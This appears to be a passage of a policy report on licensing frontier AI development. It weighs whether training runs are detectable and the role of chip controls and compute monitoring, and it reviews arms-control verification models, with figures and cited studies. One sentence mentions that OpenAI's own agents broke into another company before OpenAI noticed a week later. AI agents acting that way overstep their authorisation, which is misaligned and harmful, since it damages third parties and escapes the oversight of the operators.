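| Bank balance sheets | No: promises to pay leave no outward sign | Yes: banks file reports under their own names | Partly: firms can leave debts out | Partly: reports are quarterly, but a run can take a day | Yes: the regulator can close a bank, though it may act late |
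| Radio transmitters | Yes: anyone in range can receive the signal | Partly: bearings lead to a building, not always to the operator | Yes: officers can measure the signal from the street | Partly: brief or moving signals can escape | Partly: pirates ignore fines and replace seized equipment |
| Lawful drugs | No: the evidence is in sales reports | Yes: nearly every handler registers | Yes, as far as the pharmacy | Partly: analysts waited for a full year of data | Yes: the DEA can suspend a registration, though it did so less and less |
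| Illicit drugs | Partly: satellites see poppy fields but not fentanyl laboratories | No: producers register with nobody | Partly: nobody can count the laboratories | Partly: poppies grow for months, but fentanyl gives no such warning | Partly: producers find new suppliers and chemicals |
| Large training runs | Yes, above about 10 MW | Partly: a site's owner may not be its user | Partly: power use gives a rough count of chips, not their workload | Partly: a new site gives a year's warning, an existing one may give none | Yes, if the law allows it: the site cannot move |
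| Fine-tuning | No: it may need one chip for a day | Partly: cloud companies know their customers, but nobody knows every private owner | Partly: regulators rely on the modifier's own estimate | No: the work can finish within a day or two | Partly: only on rented chips |
| Inference | Partly: public services advertise, private servers do not | Partly: customers can open accounts in false names | Partly: developers count tokens, private users report nothing | Partly: only if someone reads the logs soon enough | Partly: providers can close accounts but cannot reach private servers |

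The first and last columns often don't match. Bank regulators and the DEA can stop activities that have no outward signs, while the FCC can easily hear pirate stations that it struggles to shut down. Of the activities in the table, large training runs are most like reactors, but fine-tuning is more like making fentanyl.

### The case that licensing cannot be enforced

In 2023, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the case against licensing in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, an essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They argued that malicious developers would ignore a licensing rule, so governments would have to watch data centres for large training runs. As training became cheaper, governments would have to watch more of them, and eventually too many people could afford to train a given model for anyone to police.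 Licensing would therefore gain governments a few years at most.

Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that training an image-recognition system to a fixed standard became 44 times cheaper between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7 times cheaper each year. They also cited Falcon, then one of the most capable open language models, which took 384 chips 60 days to train. Those roughly 553,000 chip-hours would have cost between $0.8 million and $2.3 million at the cloud prices they quote.

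They also argued that licensing would concentrate power. If thousands of applications relied on a few licensed models, one security flaw could affect them all, and the licensed companies would gain even more influence over policy.

Narayanan and Kapoor have since put more emphasis on an alternative. Their *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, recommended resilience, which means defences throughout society that limit the damage from AI no matter who builds it. Their *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the institute in May 2026, argues that attempts to stop AI from spreading are brittle because they rely on a single choke point. It also says that governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience, and that without that investment they may have to take more onerous and less effective measures.

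The physicist Steven Koonin, a former US under secretary for science, argues in *Regulating AI Development* (2026) that AI lacks the physical signs that make nuclear inspection possible, and that training a 70-billion-parameter model on rented chips looks the same as forecasting the weather. The two do look the same from the street, but the largest training runs need sites that researchers already map from satellite images, and a probe on a chip's power cables can usually distinguish training from other work. Koonin would still require AI companies to keep records of incidents and of their models' capabilities, and to open those records to a government body. He objects to controlling who develops AI but accepts supervision of known companies.

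### The case for licensing frontier developers

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) argues for regulating the most capable models before they cause harm. Its 24 contributors included academics and staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. It says that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse once a model is in wide use, and that models spread quickly. It calls for safety standards, a duty to register and report, and a way to enforce both. One option for enforcement is to license the release of frontier models and potentially their development. The paper says its definition of a frontier model is too imprecise for a law.

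That year, US senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed a framework for licensing advanced models. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, describes how such a system might work. For example, Microsoft could need a licence for a data centre, while OpenAI would need one to train a model there and another to release it. Licensing only the release would be too late if thieves copied the model from a poorly secured data centre during training. Smith also warns that overly broad rules could entrench a few powerful companies.

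Some supporters of controls have since stressed the dangers of those controls. Ansari cites an article in which Anderljung, Lennart Heim and Haydn Belfield warn that intrusive monitoring of computing could infringe civil liberties and that central control could entrench inequalities of power. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for governments to block or reverse the release of frontier models that fail safety tests, according to Open Magazine's *Why the Hands-Off Approach to AI Regulation Is Ending*. His company would probably get a licence, so critics who worry about incumbents may discount his support.

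In 2026 the US government came close to licensing AI without passing a law. Anthropic unveiled a model called Mythos in April, and the White House intervened to restrict it. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* notes that the White House had no specific authority to block a release and that Anthropic could in theory have refused. It quotes Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, who called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime". *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* (Rinehart 2026) also describes a shift from free release to ad hoc licensing. According to Lawfare, Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, suggested requiring developers to prove their models safe before release, as drug companies must. However, Koonin reports that an executive order in June created only a voluntary testing scheme and stated that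 it should not be read as authorizing mandatory licensing.

### Which premises have held up

Narayanan and Kapoor were right that costs would keep falling. Even by the lower estimates, costs for language models are falling about threefold a year, faster than in their image-recognition example. The best open-weight models now trail the best closed ones by only a few months.

But the largest training runs have also grown. A 100-day run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would need about 29,000 of the chips assumed earlier, 75 times as many as Falcon used, so few companies can afford one. In a 2023 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor allowed that a rule limited to the most powerful models might be more feasible, but argued that governments would need extraordinary powers unless every capable developer complied. The Mythos case suggests that a government can restrain a prominent company with very little legal power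 or surveillance, though it is weaker evidence about a company that refuses to comply.

Events have also supported some of the premises for regulation. In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues wrote that models already in use did not yet appear to have the dangerous abilities they feared. Three years later the White House was treating Mythos as a matter of national security, and OpenAI took a week to discover that its own agents had broken into another company. The claim that models spread quickly has held up too, but while Anderljung and colleagues see it as a reason to act before release, Narayanan and Kapoor see it as a reason to expect such efforts to fail.

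The disagreement is therefore partly about how much a delay is worth. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, says something that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop with a good gaming chip only a couple of years later. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she rejects trying to stop the spread altogether but would use the delay as an "adaptation buffer", a time to build defences. The few years that Narayanan and Kapoor dismiss could justify a licence if governments used them this way, but would achieve much less if governments neglected resilience, as both say they have so far.

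### Is being conspicuous enough?

Pirate radio is good evidence that regulators can see an illegal activity and still fail to stop it. A defender of AI licensing can reply that pirates are unusually hard to punish because they have little money and can replace a seized transmitter cheaply. In contrast, 29,000 AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $870 million, and a court could order the police to seize them. A company with that much to lose is easier to deter than a broadcaster who cannot pay a fine.

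The opioid case is harder to answer this way, because drug distributors were wealthy companies with known addresses. The DEA had their sales figures and could suspend the distributors, but its lawyers grew cautious after a setback in court, and its ordinary procedures took months. An AI regulator might face richer opponents and more public resistance. Koonin expects doctors, farmers, software developers and others who benefit from AI to oppose any lasting restraint.

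A regulator can stop a new training run without switching off the models people already use. Suspending a drug distributor might leave patients without medicine that week, whereas suspending a run withholds a product that does not exist yet. The developer and its investors would still lose money and might sue, so the regulator would need clear legal authority and a quick procedure. A conspicuous site helps the regulator prove that a run is taking place, but it does not provide that authority or procedure.

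### Is it necessary?

Governments cannot see from outside what banks and drug companies do, yet they supervise both, so not every licensing system depends on physical signs. Koonin replies that banks are a special case because they need a charter, deposit insurance and access to the central bank. An AI company that disliked its supervisors could move abroad, spread out its work or publish its models.

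Moving to another country would take the largest developers a long time, because a big data centre usually takes more than a year to build and the new country would also have to supply the power and obtain the chips. A government could make developers depend on it, as banks do, by letting only licensed developers buy or rent large clusters. Developers would then have a reason to make themselves known. But this would be less effective if another country offered the same chips without conditions.

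AI companies' transactions also leave two sets of records. The seller records a chip purchase, the utility records the electricity and the landlord records the rent, much as a bank and its customer both record a deposit. These records can show how much computing power a company has, even if nobody can see the building. They show much less about how the company uses the chips, because a developer that owns its data centre may be the only one with a record of that. To find out, a regulator would need power readings, an inspection or the developer's logs.

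Licensing can therefore transfer to AI development that other parties have to record and report, so the claim that it transfers only where development is physically conspicuous is too narrow. Neither condition holds when someone fine-tunes a downloaded model on a server at home, because nobody else sees the work or takes part in it.

### Can a choke point replace physical signs?

Advanced chips are the obvious input for AI regulators to control. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) compares them with nuclear fuel, because few countries could enrich or reprocess fuel on an industrial scale and few developers have enough chips to train an advanced model. The United States already takes this approach to larger radioactive sources, which satellites cannot detect, by requiring sellers to check the buyer's licence.

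Restricting inputs may have only a brief effect, as it did when methamphetamine producers lost two major suppliers of ingredients and recovered within months. Chip buyers have fewer alternatives, but that may not last. Ansari reports that some experts think China is years or decades from self-sufficiency in chips, while others see Chinese chips approaching recent Western designs. Ansari also cites a game-theoretic model in which overly strict export controls backfire by pushing the rival country to develop its own chips faster.

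Some proposed controls may also arrive too late. Ansari cites an estimate that chips with built-in meters for counting computation would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four to become widespread, or five and a half to eight years in all. If the computation needed for a given model falls threefold each year, a run that takes 29,000 chips today would then need:

29,000 ÷ 3<sup>5.5</sup> ≈ 69 chips, or 29,000 ÷ 3<sup>8</sup> ≈ 4 chips.

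This assumes that the chips themselves do not improve. Such meters could still help a government supervise the largest runs of that time, but they could not keep today's capabilities within a licensed group.

Governments could use existing tools sooner. They could start recording chip sales now, and Ansari argues that chips need only show evidence of tampering, not resist every attack. A buyer of a single server would still attract little attention. But as long as few companies make the chips, regulators can track large purchases through those companies instead of relying on physical signs.

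### Must a licence catch small developers?

If the aim is to limit who works at the frontier, the regulator may not have to find everyone who develops AI. A company trying to reach the frontier usually needs investors, hundreds of staff and paying customers, any of whom could reveal its work. Anderljung and colleagues likewise propose rules for only a resource-intensive subset of AI work. If a law covered training runs at least a tenth as large as a 200 MW frontier run, the smallest covered run would draw about 20 MW, twice the level at which satellite detection becomes reliable.

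Some frontier developers don't need customers. A government programme may have public funds, a company might use its best model only for its own research, and others give their models away. Just Security gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese company that published a model's weights in January 2025. One reply is that these projects still need chips and staff, and that publishing a model draws attention to its developer. A domestic regulator could then block the developer's next model, but could not stop the published one from spreading.

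Small developers matter more if the licence is meant to prevent a particular harm, such as help with making a biological weapon, because older models could still cause that harm. The regulator would then have to find hundreds or thousands of small developers, or governments would have to rely on other defences.

A licence based on safety standards lets a rejected company improve and apply again, but a fixed limit on the number of developers would shut it out once all the places were taken, however safe it became. The limit would give such companies a stronger reason to move just outside the rule, as Goodhart found with banks, and would strengthen the objection that licensing protects incumbents. A government could reduce both problems by licensing every developer that met its standards, though it would then have to accept that the number might grow.

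### Inspection and military secrets

A domestic licence cannot bind a foreign developer, so limiting development worldwide would take an agreement between governments. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains why such agreements often fail even when both sides would gain. Each side needs enough information to know that the other is complying, but its inspectors may also learn things that would help their country in a war.

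Their model can be written in a simplified form. Let λ be the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, τ the chance that the rival detects a failed attempt, and *k* the cost of trying. Let *G* be what the cheat gains by arming instead of being caught, and *S* the benefit of the deal that the two sides can share. If we ignore the small discount from one period to the next, a deal without inspectors can hold when

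[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*.

Suppose λ is 10%, *k* is 1, *G* is 100 and *S* is 20. The rival then has to detect at least 39% of failed attempts. If satellites and spies would catch only 20%, the deal needs inspectors. But if inspectors learned where to strike, their own government might prefer attacking to keeping the deal.

Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in several periods. They argue that Iraq obstructed inspectors after the Gulf War because it feared that the United States would use the inspectors' findings to overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it was hiding weapons. Between the world wars, the great powers' most successful agreement covered only large warships, which spies could count. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered weapons that each side could monitor from outside.

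Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, examine 24 technologies with both military and civilian uses. They ask how easily an outsider can tell the two uses apart, and how widely armed forces and industry use the technology:

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles: few obstacles to a deal | Warships and aircraft: deals that rely on spying or restricted inspections |
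| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: deals with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons and space systems: almost no deals |

Nuclear plants can make fuel or bomb material with the same equipment, but states accepted inspectors because a visit to a civilian plant reveals little about a country's military forces. Vaynman and Volpe put AI in what they call the "dead zone". They instead suggest agreements on how states use AI, though other states could then respond to a violation only after it had done damage.

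The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, likewise says that treating AI as a weapon to count and cap is a category error, because AI is a general-purpose technology. Defenders answer that governments can count chips. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports Baker's argument that focusing on chips could make verification about as manageable as it has been for nuclear weapons, if researchers develop the methods in advance.

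A limit on the size of training runs also avoids part of Vaynman and Volpe's problem. Because the limit applies to both civilian and military models, inspectors would have to distinguish training from other work but wouldn't have to tell the two kinds of model apart. They could still learn secrets, because the same data centre may serve customers, intelligence agencies and the armed forces. This is less of a problem for a domestic licensing office, whose inspectors work for the same state, although the office still has to protect companies' trade secrets.

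### Warnings from arms control

In *Proving the Negative*, an article for the national-security site War on the Rocks, Daley (2026) applies these lessons to a possible agreement between the United States and China. Each country would declare its training runs above a certain size in advance and let the other monitor them. Daley thinks this is workable for now because a large run needs enough chips and power to be visible, and it leaves evidence before the model is finished.

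Even so, he warns that three familiar problems could make one another worse. Information that proves compliance can also reveal a country's secrets. Better analysis increases that risk, because a series of harmless-looking reports might show how quickly a laboratory works or how much computing a country could mobilise. And governments have to decide politically how much doubt to accept. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a complete nuclear test ban and the United States wanted seven, but the right number could not be settled scientifically. That year's treaty left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify.

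In Daley's account, a state that fears spying restricts access, which leaves its rival with more doubt. Opponents of the agreement then use that doubt to demand more intrusive inspections, and the fear of spying grows. He proposes monitoring systems that release only the information needed to prove compliance, and joint tests before negotiations begin. He admits nobody has shown that such systems would work against a state.

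### Domestic licensing as evidence for a rival

RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?*, a 2026 report by Tobias Sytsma and Alvin Moon, offers another reason for domestic licensing. It models two states racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Each state first decides how closely to oversee its own AI industry. Then, in each period until AGI arrives, it chooses whether to comply with an agreement, race openly or cheat in secret.

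A state cannot prove to a rival that its companies have stopped an activity if it does not know what they are doing. RAND therefore describes licences, chip registers and audits as part of a country's security. Whether an agreement is feasible depends on the state that finds openness harder to accept, so it could make sense for one rival to help the other build its oversight system.

Sytsma and Moon also find limits. Fear of a shared catastrophe would deter some cheating, but not cheating by a state that mainly wanted to reach AGI first. The threat of punishment weakens as AGI gets closer, because there is less time to carry it out. A rival might not believe a licensing office controlled by the government it suspects, so domestic records would still need some independent check.

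*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how the time available to respond might shrink during a pause. Gan supposes that two countries stop advancing their models but keep adding chips, doubling their computing power every six months. At first, a country six months behind would need a year of secret work to catch up. Two years into the pause, it would need only 5.7 months.

A shorter warning requires more monitoring, and eventually the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to one side. In Gan's main example, this happens 18.9 months into the pause, when the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring delays this point to 31.8 months, and doubling it prevents an agreement from the start. These figures are illustrative, but even 31.8 months is little more than half the five-year pause proposed in Plan A. Governments could gain time by making monitoring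 cheaper or responding faster. They could also limit the growth in chips, which would be easier to check from outside than what the chips are used for.
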